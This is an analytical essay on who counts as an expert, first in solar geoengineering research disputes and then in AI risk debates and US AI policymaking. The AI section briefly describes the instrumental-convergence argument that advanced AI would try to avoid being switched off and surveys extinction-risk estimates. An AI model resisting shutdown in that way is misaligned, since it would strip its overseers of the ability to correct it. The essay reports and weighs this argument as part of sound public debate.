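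The Council had good reasons to object early. The researchers did intend the flight as a step towards releasing particles. *Dimming the midnight sun?* also explains that Indigenous peoples have often found that "consultation" means being told what others have already decided, and that their only chance to stop a project may be at the beginning.

But the Council's claim to Kiruna supports only part of what it asked for. Researchers who want to launch something controversial from Saami land should ask the Saami first. The Council, though, wanted the work to stop everywhere until there was "full, global consensus", and the Saami have no greater right than anyone else to decide whether people in other countries may study the technology. Even *Dimming the midnight sun?*, which is sympathetic to the Council, warns that the Council may have demanded too much by setting a condition that was impossible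 to meet.

The same study criticizes the researchers more harshly than its evidence supports. It says the committee promised in its mission statement to consult Indigenous leaders, but a footnote says the committee probably added those words after it received the letter. The study also suggests that the team hoped the Saami would not notice the flight. A less sinister explanation is that Harvard had set up the committee for an experiment in the United States, as Talati (2024) recalls in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*.

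### Did SCoPEx face an unreasonable standard?

The Council's letter quotes the researchers' comments on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. They wrote that no single project should have to answer questions such as whether deploying solar geoengineering is ethical and who should decide. They said other fields had not had to settle such questions before doing research, and that this "should not be the burden" for theirs.

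SilverLining, an American non-profit that promotes this kind of research, argued in its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* that reviewers should check the experiment only for physical dangers and scientific quality. It said nobody should delay SCoPEx to discuss wider implications, or let "the opinions of non-scientists" influence it. The public could have a say in whether to fund or use the technology in general. SilverLining also argued that delay would do serious harm, because people threatened by climate change need the results.

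The researchers were right about the physical risk. Talati points to larger outdoor experiments in other fields, including one in which scientists put thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into a Florida estuary. Small tests can also show that a method will not work. Legal Planet's *Arguments over solar geoengineering research* (2021) adds that such tests give a more realistic picture than models or laboratory studies.

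SilverLining's division of the questions resembles the one Collins and Evans proposed between technical and political matters. It works only if somebody is available to take up the political questions, and in 2021 nobody was. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly only for an assessment of geoengineering, and withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree. Sikina Jinnah, who co-chaired Harvard's committee, told her university, UC Santa Cruz, that SCoPEx arose in a "governance desert". Critics used a small balloon experiment to raise much larger questions because they had no better place to raise them. The researchers could fairly reply that this was not their fault, and that no meeting in Kiruna could settle who should control the world's temperature.

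### What the committee members thought had failed

Ten members of the committee published their own account, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, in the journal *Science* in August 2024 (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that a separate committee for each experiment was a poor way to oversee the field, and that governments should begin to coordinate the rules. Jinnah told Calma that researchers have to involve the public even when they expect an experiment to have no noticeable effect, because so many people care deeply about the issue.

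Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its life, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that Harvard created the committee several years into the project, too late to influence the early decisions. Some outsiders accused it of existing to justify the experiment. The committee and the research team struggled over which of them should lead public engagement, and the engagement never happened. Bedsworth thinks research teams need social scientists as well as engineers, so that they can act on the advice they get.

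The members are candid about their own failures, but some have an interest in the remedy. Talati founded DSG, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, which works on rules for such research, and Jinnah is a research partner there. Earlier consultation might not have saved the Swedish flight. Given how Larsson Blind described the Council's reaction to the whole idea, the Saami might just have refused sooner, though that would still have been better for everyone than a refusal after the team had booked the launch.

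### A British test and a Californian one

British researchers had run into similar trouble a decade earlier. The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project, or SPICE, planned to test a balloon and hose by spraying a small amount of water. The research councils withheld the money until they had advice from an independent panel of academics and one representative of an NGO. The team had to show that the test was safe and legal, explain it clearly to the public, consider what it might lead to, and consult people with an interest in it. So from the start the panel asked some of the questions that SCoPEx's researchers wanted to leave to others.

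Despite the procedure, the team abandoned the test in 2012 amid opposition from a network of campaigners and questions about an earlier patent application for some of the technology, according to Cressey, in *Canceled*. Jinnah and Dove say the patent involved a member of the team, that concerns about public engagement also contributed, and that people still argue about the reasons. Ownership, a subject the nanotechnology programmes had mostly avoided, helped to stop the SPICE experiment, and people could ask who would profit without understanding aerosols.

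In April 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. The team was studying marine cloud brightening, which would use salt particles to make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. City staff had given permission, but the organisers kept the details quiet until the test had started because they feared that critics would try to stop them. This was roughly the approach that SilverLining, which supported the project, had wanted for SCoPEx when it tried to keep public opinion away from that experiment.

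The city paused the spraying, and in June the council voted unanimously not to let it resume. The equipment had run for a total of 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won't Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that one person at the council meeting complained that the organisers had gone "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny".

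Alameda's councillors, like Cambridge's in 1976, had no training in the science and used ordinary local powers to stop researchers. But Cambridge then questioned experts for months and allowed the work under conditions, while Alameda ended its test even though independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. The organisers' secrecy was a good reason to distrust them, but not evidence that the salt was dangerous.

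Researchers in Australia made more progress by seeking consent first. Before testing cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef, they obtained the consent of a local Indigenous organisation, the Manduburra, which sent an observer. The ETC Group still attacked the experiment, without mentioning that the Manduburra had agreed to it. *Dimming the midnight sun?* concludes that Indigenous consent seems to matter to the ETC Group only when Indigenous people share its opinion.

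### A proposal to rule the technology out

In 2022 a group of mostly European academics called on governments to sign an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. They wanted it to ban deployment, outdoor experiments, patents and public funding for developing the technology, and to stop international bodies from treating it as a policy option. By January 2026 more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the call, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. Many of them believe that no institution could govern the technology fairly over the very long time it would have to run, and they worry that it would delay cuts in emissions.

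Other academics replied with open letters in favour of research. Jinnah and Dove report that critics of the proposal objected especially that its limits on international assessment would leave governments less informed about a potentially dangerous technology. The campaign's supporters say they do not want to ban atmospheric or climate science. But the ban they propose on outdoor experiments would have covered SCoPEx, however little it released.

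Some organisations would rather bring more people into the research. The Degrees Initiative has funded more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries, who have published some of the first studies of how solar geoengineering might affect Africa, South America and the Caribbean. These scientists can advise their own governments, which would otherwise have to rely on American and European experts. Southern researchers did not start the programme, which grew out of a partnership between the Royal Society, an American environmental group and an academy for the developing world based in Italy.

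### Who speaks for the people affected?

Both camps say they want to protect vulnerable countries, but began largely in rich ones. Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, objects that academics developed the non-use proposal mainly at institutions in the Global North. Hassan works for DSG, and acknowledges that it is also based in the North and depends on philanthropic funding.

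Governments have a better claim to speak for their populations. Africa's environment ministers, who represent 54 countries, called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and again in 2025, though Hassan notes that civil society was largely absent from their discussions. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, the African Group warned that the technology might pose "existential risks" to the continent, and also proposed a scientific group with balanced regional membership. A government can oppose using a technology and still want its own experts to study it, so neither camp can fully claim African support.

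A government may also be more hostile than its citizens. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, after an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide there without consulting anyone. Yet early studies suggest that Mexicans are more open to solar geoengineering than Americans or Britons. In 2024 Mexico condemned experiments that lacked the consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities. Jinnah and Dove take this wording as a sign that Mexico's opposition is conditional.

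Small communities can be just as divided. One of the two Haida band councils on Haida Gwaii, in British Columbia, agreed to an experiment that fertilised the ocean with iron. Many Haida people rejected the project and said the council did not speak for the majority. Researchers who want consent therefore have to find out who is entitled to give it.

The Saami also have something to lose if nobody cools the planet. When snow thaws in midwinter and freezes again, the ice keeps reindeer from their food, and herders have to buy expensive fodder. The Saami Council knows this and wants faster cuts in emissions instead of solar geoengineering. Its members are entitled to make that choice for themselves, but a farmer in a hotter country might choose differently.

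### New money and new rules

Britain now has the largest public programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body launched in 2023, is funding 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments. It has promised to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor work. An independent committee that includes Talati oversees the research, and critics have used freedom-of-information rules to request documents. These arrangements give local people access and perhaps an answer, but being consulted does not in itself let them refuse an experiment.

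Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has far fewer people to answer to, and because it writes its own code of conduct, it can also decide which critics to hear. It is developing a reflective particle that it intends to patent and sell to governments. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, published in November 2025, Hulme noted that Stardust had just raised $60 million, the largest venture investment so far in a company of this kind. Stardust hired Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, to advise it on governance. He told it to publish its planned voluntary code quickly, have outsiders check its work and consider making its intellectual property freely available. The company welcomed his report, but by early 2025 it had not said that it would give up control of its inventions. In December 2025 Talati wrote that Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research, had no outside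 oversight and had told the public nothing about its outdoor activity.

In February 2026 DSG joined an Indian policy institute and two American organisations in announcing a platform for governing this research, which they planned to launch in July. Institutions that joined would disclose their plans and funding, according to the American Geophysical Union, one of the partners (AGU, 2026). The platform would also offer independent scientific review and set expectations for getting free, prior and informed consent from Indigenous or directly affected communities. ARIA said it would work towards being the first institution to adopt the rules. The rules could help a careful university avoid Harvard's mistakes, but they are voluntary, so a secretive company can ignore them.

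The UN Environment Programme published a working paper on 12 May 2026. It found that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response", but it supported more research, including outdoor experiments. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a reply from academics in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, welcomes the finding but rejects the recommendation for more research. The academics argue that better models cannot settle who would control the planet's temperature. They also argue that "participation is not consent", and criticise the UN paper for offering to include affected people without giving them the power to decide.

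They are right about the difference, but their proposal has a similar weakness. A treaty between governments banning all outdoor experiments would also have banned the one at the Great Barrier Reef, which the Manduburra had consented to. If affected people have the right to refuse an experiment on their territory, they should arguably also have the right to accept a harmless one.

### Does blocking open research drive it into secrecy?

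Several supporters of research warn that if critics stop open projects, the work will continue in secret. Bedsworth quotes with alarm what one of SCoPEx's leaders said after the Swedish cancellation: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Talati fears that work will move to companies and armed forces, outside public oversight.

The Alameda test is the best evidence for this worry, because its organisers kept quiet about it to avoid opposition. But secrecy is a poor strategy for researchers who need a city's permission and a well-known ship. In Alameda it gave opponents one of their strongest arguments, and the test ended almost at once.

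Stardust is weaker evidence because a company that hopes to sell a patented particle has commercial reasons for secrecy, regardless of what happened in Sweden. There is also no sign that its investors would otherwise have paid for a university experiment. Open research can also help private companies. According to the ETC Group, Make Sunsets has admitted that it based its Mexican flights on Keith's work.

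Funding for open research continued after the cancellations. In 2024 one foundation, Quadrature, planned to spend $40 million on the field over three years, twice what all foundations and wealthy donors had given between 2008 and 2018. ARIA announced its outdoor experiments after SCoPEx and Alameda had both been cancelled, and it had an oversight committee and had promised consultation before the experiments began.

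Some researchers have evidently become more secretive and others more careful to consult, but there are too few projects to say which response is more common. Researchers decide for themselves how open to be. If critics had to withdraw an objection whenever a project might otherwise proceed in secret, they could never successfully object to anything. Binding rules for both companies and universities would address secrecy more directly, but ARIA's committee oversees only the research that ARIA funds.

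## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

The Saami Council was clearly an outsider to the Harvard research whose balloon flight it opposed. In arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence, it is harder to tell practitioners from outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, started out by trying to build a general AI himself, as Transformer's *Book Review* recounts. He did not succeed, so he is a practitioner only if failed attempts count. Geoffrey Hinton is both a practitioner and a critic. He helped to invent the methods companies use now, which differ from Yudkowsky's, then left Google in 2023 to warn people about where they might lead.

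### Leading practitioners disagree

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton's "gut" feeling is that there is a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction, according to the BJGP Life book review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero. Anyone who plans to trust the people who built the technology has to choose between these estimates or average them, and the average is still a 5–10% chance of extinction.

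Other researchers are divided too. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and another computer scientist, Melanie Mitchell, argued that it does not. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio's side, complains in *Munk AI debate* that the speakers often talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to a city where an outsider can say that fires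 seldom spread, but the fire chief has to think about the danger constantly.

LeCun and Mitchell were also on the same side for different reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, but he expected it to come from designs like his own rather than from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mitchell expected neither approach to produce anything that dangerous in the foreseeable future. She also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Other researchers can examine LeCun's design and judge whether it would stay under control, as Byrnes did; he thinks it would not. But they have no comparable way to determine whether extinction or present harms deserve the public's attention first.

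### What an expert would need to know

A warning that AI could kill everyone combines claims about what current systems do, how fast they will improve, how systems much more capable than today's would behave, what harm would follow and how much of this risk people should accept. Few people have training in more than one or two of these subjects.

Engineers who build a model know how they trained it and see results that outsiders do not, but testing a finished system takes different skills. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs that they had not built, without needing to see the companies' code. They found that the programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

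People inside AI companies have an advantage in predicting next year's models, because they may already be training them. Over longer periods, progress also depends on chips, electricity and investment, which economists and energy engineers may understand better.

Nobody has yet worked with an AI that surpasses people at everything, so nobody has contributory expertise in how one would behave. Machine learning researchers can look for early signs of that behavior in current models, and others reason from theory. One standard argument, called instrumental convergence, is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as not being switched off. Assessing this argument requires knowledge of how training shapes a model and an ability to spot circular reasoning, which is more a philosopher's skill.

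Many people who build AI have not studied these arguments. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name, and 33% were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that better communication could start with these ideas, but worried people also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and a sceptic may have stopped reading because the first arguments seemed weak. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship to which Field himself belonged, and they knew less than the other respondents about some of the harder ideas in machine learning.

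Building models is poor preparation for predicting harm to society. A biologist is better placed than a model builder to judge whether a chatbot's instructions would help someone make a dangerous virus, and a labour economist knows more about what happens when a town loses its main employer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for this by dividing AI risk into 24 areas and asking participants to rate the severity of only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 participants felt able to judge each area.

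Building a model also doesn't give anyone special authority over how much danger other people should accept. In Collins and Evans's terms, that question belongs to the political part of a decision. Bommasani (2025) makes a similar distinction in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. He thinks that scientists could agree on which tests of AI models to trust, but that whether to regulate AI now depends on broader ideology. He found no established process for reaching a scientific consensus on AI policy, so he wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to develop one. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that experts disagree most about extreme risks. The process would therefore probably help least with the question that divides Hinton and LeCun.

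### Attacking the person or answering the argument

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former software engineer, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics often object that neither man has done the technical work to justify such a confident prediction. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, made a careful version of this objection to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wrote that Yudkowsky's early technical work "hasn't ultimately had much clear usefulness for AI development". In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, sooner than Drexler expected, and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team could build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.

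Garfinkel admits that he picked out the bad predictions and that he mostly doesn't answer Yudkowsky's arguments. He only wants people to be wary of taking Yudkowsky's word, and failed predictions are relevant to that. They are much less relevant once Yudkowsky has set out his reasons, because readers can then examine them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu did examine the arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a species that loves ice cream. They conclude that developers cannot predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, while training adjusts the whole neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, and people raised in a culture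 that condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too. Anyone who understands training can assess this reply without knowing who Yudkowsky is.

They also call the book's approach "more theology than science" because it offers almost no evidence from existing AI. They do not expect evidence from a superintelligence, but they want a theory that researchers can test on present systems. This demand is reasonable, but an untested theory may still be true. As one reader of their essay objected, some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so part of the case has to rest on logic.

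Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin their essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their financial stake is a good reason to check their claims about how safely current AIs behave, but it has no bearing on whether training resembles evolution. In *More Was Possible*, Collier wrote that she was "not the most qualified person" to say whether to take the book seriously, then criticised it for examples that don't quite make sense and premises it does not fully explain. Readers can check these criticisms against the book.

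Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, attracts scorn for doubting AI's abilities. In March 2022 he published an essay arguing that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall". The next month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", which many readers took to be about Marcus. Critics also point out that Marcus has never built a leading model. He did found a machine learning company, which Uber bought in 2016, but neither fact is evidence about whether progress was about to stall. A much better answer to Marcus than Altman's joke came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

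Critics accuse researchers who study AI's present harms of ignoring a greater danger. In May 2023 CNN asked Hinton about Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. He said that such concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. This comparison does not show that Gebru was wrong about anything, even though extinction would be worse than biased software. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) make the opposite complaint, that "hype about hypothetical existential risks" draws attention away from present harms. They support it partly by describing Elon Musk's opinions on who should have children and vote. One reader replied that those opinions had nothing to do with AI risk and that the passage looked like an attempt to discredit concern about existential risk by association.

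Company staff who warn about AI face a different suspicion, that frightening people is good for business. Techdirt makes this charge in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*: "The paranoia is the marketing." Several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In a 2026 reply, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that such systems are many technical innovations away. He also calls the people at these companies "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". He mentions OpenAI's interest in selling shares as a possible motive for a reckless experiment, but thinks sincere belief explains more.

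Newport got both kinds of reply himself. One reader pointed out that the best models had scored about 2% on a hard reasoning test early in the year and solved it completely by September. Another complained about "amateurs with professorial titles".

A financial interest can lead people to exaggerate a technology's danger or to play it down. A company that makes its product sound frighteningly powerful may gain customers, but it may also attract regulators. If its employees own shares, that is a reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show which way they are biased.

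### Specialists and forecasters

Forecasting contests can test whether specialists make more accurate predictions than other people. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

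Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Specialists had given the mathematical olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such tests of AI, specialists gave an average of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped, although four tests are not many. But participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about existential risk as the rest, so accuracy on those questions gives little guidance on whom to believe about extinction.

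The institute also regularly surveys specialists (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. The median specialist saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe this century that killed more than a tenth of humanity at 10% if AI improved rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it improved slowly. Some of the disagreement about AI's dangers may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

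The superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than the specialists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, they expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work by 2047, three years earlier than the specialists did. Both dates assume that this happens this century. Both groups may still be too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, testers had measured a new Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes on the same measure.

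In the autumn of 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 people from 37 countries, all of them specialists. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For 18 of the 24 areas of risk, participants saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. This is less extreme than it sounds next to Hinton's estimate, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

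Saeri and colleagues required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and they counted work on AI governance. Some participants had volunteered, and the researchers warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. But specialists were not always the most alarmed about their own subject. Those who knew about people's overreliance on AI ranked it 20th for severity, while it came eighth when all participants chose their three greatest concerns.

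The participants also judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments. They thought that AI users and the affected public were the most exposed to harm. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, and that more data would not resolve it. The participants' answer is sensible, but the study did not ask the affected public whether it agreed.

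### The Pope's moral claim

Pope Leo XIV's claim to be heard on AI does not depend on technical knowledge. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reports. He also said that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, and the world needs institutions to put them into practice.

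Some people in the industry have been dismissive of the Pope. In November 2025, after he urged AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted a meme mocking him and later deleted it. Other practitioners may disagree with the Pope for more serious reasons. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. That does not directly contradict the Pope, since people can care about an animal's suffering without making the animal a legal person.

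Non-Catholics can consider the Pope's argument about responsibility without accepting his authority. If courts could hold an AI system liable for harm it did, the company that built it might escape blame.

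## Who is heard when governments make AI policy

Officials seeking advice on AI must choose among experts who disagree, and their choice affects which risks they hear about. In the United States, politicians have taken advice at public hearings and private forums, through state committees and in written comments from the public. Governments have also met at a series of international summits. Critics have often been able to speak through these channels but have had more trouble getting a reply. They have had the most influence on decisions where a local council or a state prosecutor already had the power to act.

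### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six public hearings titled "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists and classifies the 21 witnesses. Eight belonged only to the technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Seven were academics, three of whom also had past or present ties to the industry. Three came from media companies or their trade associations, and one was New Hampshire's secretary of state. The other two were a former OpenAI employee and an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, and none of the 21 represented a trade union.

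Leach overstates the industry's presence when she writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Eight of the 21 witnesses in her table were from the industry, or 13 counting everyone with a past or present tie to it. Several of those 13 came to criticise the companies.

She also argues that senators adopted the industry's belief that nobody can stop AI. As one example, she cites William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, who said there was no way to put it back. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the idea from Dally. Leach's better example is that senators dropped the industry's own qualifications. Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's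 chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Two of the witnesses at that second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted one. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, because the companies were in a gold rush. He didn't say whether a pause was a good idea, although he was one of the few people in the room who could have proposed a law requiring one.

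### The closed Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough for AI. With three other senators, he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen" (VentureBeat). The first forum had 22 guests, about 60% of them well-known figures from technology companies, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that more than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, and that the organisers kept the press out. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*).

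The later guest lists were more balanced. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. "Civil society" here includes unions and civil rights groups, but also think tanks as far apart politically as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. After seven forums, 13 of the 127 guests had come from unions, five of them at a single session on the workforce. Of the 21 guests at the final session, on national security, only two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

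Even invited guests did not always get a proper exchange of views. The fourth forum allowed two hours for 16 guests. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, heard bank representatives describe the benefits of AI in lending. She wanted to say more about algorithms that discriminate against borrowers, but there was no time for her to speak again.

The eighth forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds or less to state the probability of AI doom. Bourgon gave a double-digit percentage. Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This may be true, but readers cannot check it because the meeting was private. Besides the four hosts,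 only two senators came to any part of the session.

Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, spoke at the seventh forum and defended meeting in private. In *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro 2023), he said that the senators who came wanted to learn and that nobody was looking for a partisan "zinger" to put on television. He saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes. Politicians perform for cameras, so privacy probably improved the discussion. But people outside could not tell which claims the senators had heard, or whether anyone had corrected the wrong ones.

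By the end, 165 guests had taken part in the forums. In May 2024 the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for future legislation, which said they had aimed to include developers, users, academics, unions and civil rights leaders in each forum. Industry guests at the second forum had concentrated on asking for research funding, and the roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence. It left Senate committees to work out most of the regulation that critics wanted.

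Almost all civil society groups reacted badly, according to Tech Policy Press. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, and 52 other groups and advocates released a shadow report, which Friends of the Earth published as *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. It criticises Schumer for running an "opaque" process instead of holding public hearings and working on bills. Kak and West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". It is hard to know whether Schumer meant to stall, since Congress fails to pass most of what it discusses. But Congress had passed no general law on AI when its term ended in January 2025, which suited the companies that did not want one.

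### State committees

State governments have also asked for advice. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had created committees to study AI, and it analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. Companies and government officials were well represented in the committees' work, while fewer panels included labour or community groups. The paper gives no national total for outside participants, but it counts 35 who informed New Jersey's committee, including 19 from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. The committee's report nevertheless recommended "public engagement and inclusivity".

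The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. None of the 18 discussed AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In a set of research documents on AI risk, 48% covered the first subject and 57% covered the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the research documents were written to classify risks and the committees had several other jobs. The committees also discussed some awkward subjects even though many of their guests came from companies. Half of the state reports discussed AI that works worse for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents.

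Critics who had never built a large AI model helped to change the law in California, but only after a stronger bill had been vetoed. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its sponsors included Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student campaign. This time Anthropic, itself a developer of large models, supported the critics.

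### Public comments

Anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule. Some scholars fear that companies exploit this openness by sending regulators so much technical material that only the companies can make sense of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments about AI that people and organisations sent to ten federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information.

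The researchers used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more sources than the businesses did, but not clearly more research articles. Comments from individuals contained the fewest citations.

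Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear of capture by information. They are right about the comments, but a company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources in public, and the researchers did not measure whether regulators acted on the comments. Other work they cite is less reassuring. Some studies have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. He thinks agencies mention comments partly to protect themselves in court.

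We also learn little about ordinary citizens from the study. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. This was sensible in a study of citations, since a comment of a hundred words seldom has any. But people affected by a technology may have something to say that needs no citation. One of the campaign letters came from people in the animation industry, who wrote that companies had trained AI on their work without consent or payment and were now taking their clients. They would know first-hand whether they were losing work, even if they did not know what was in the companies' training data.

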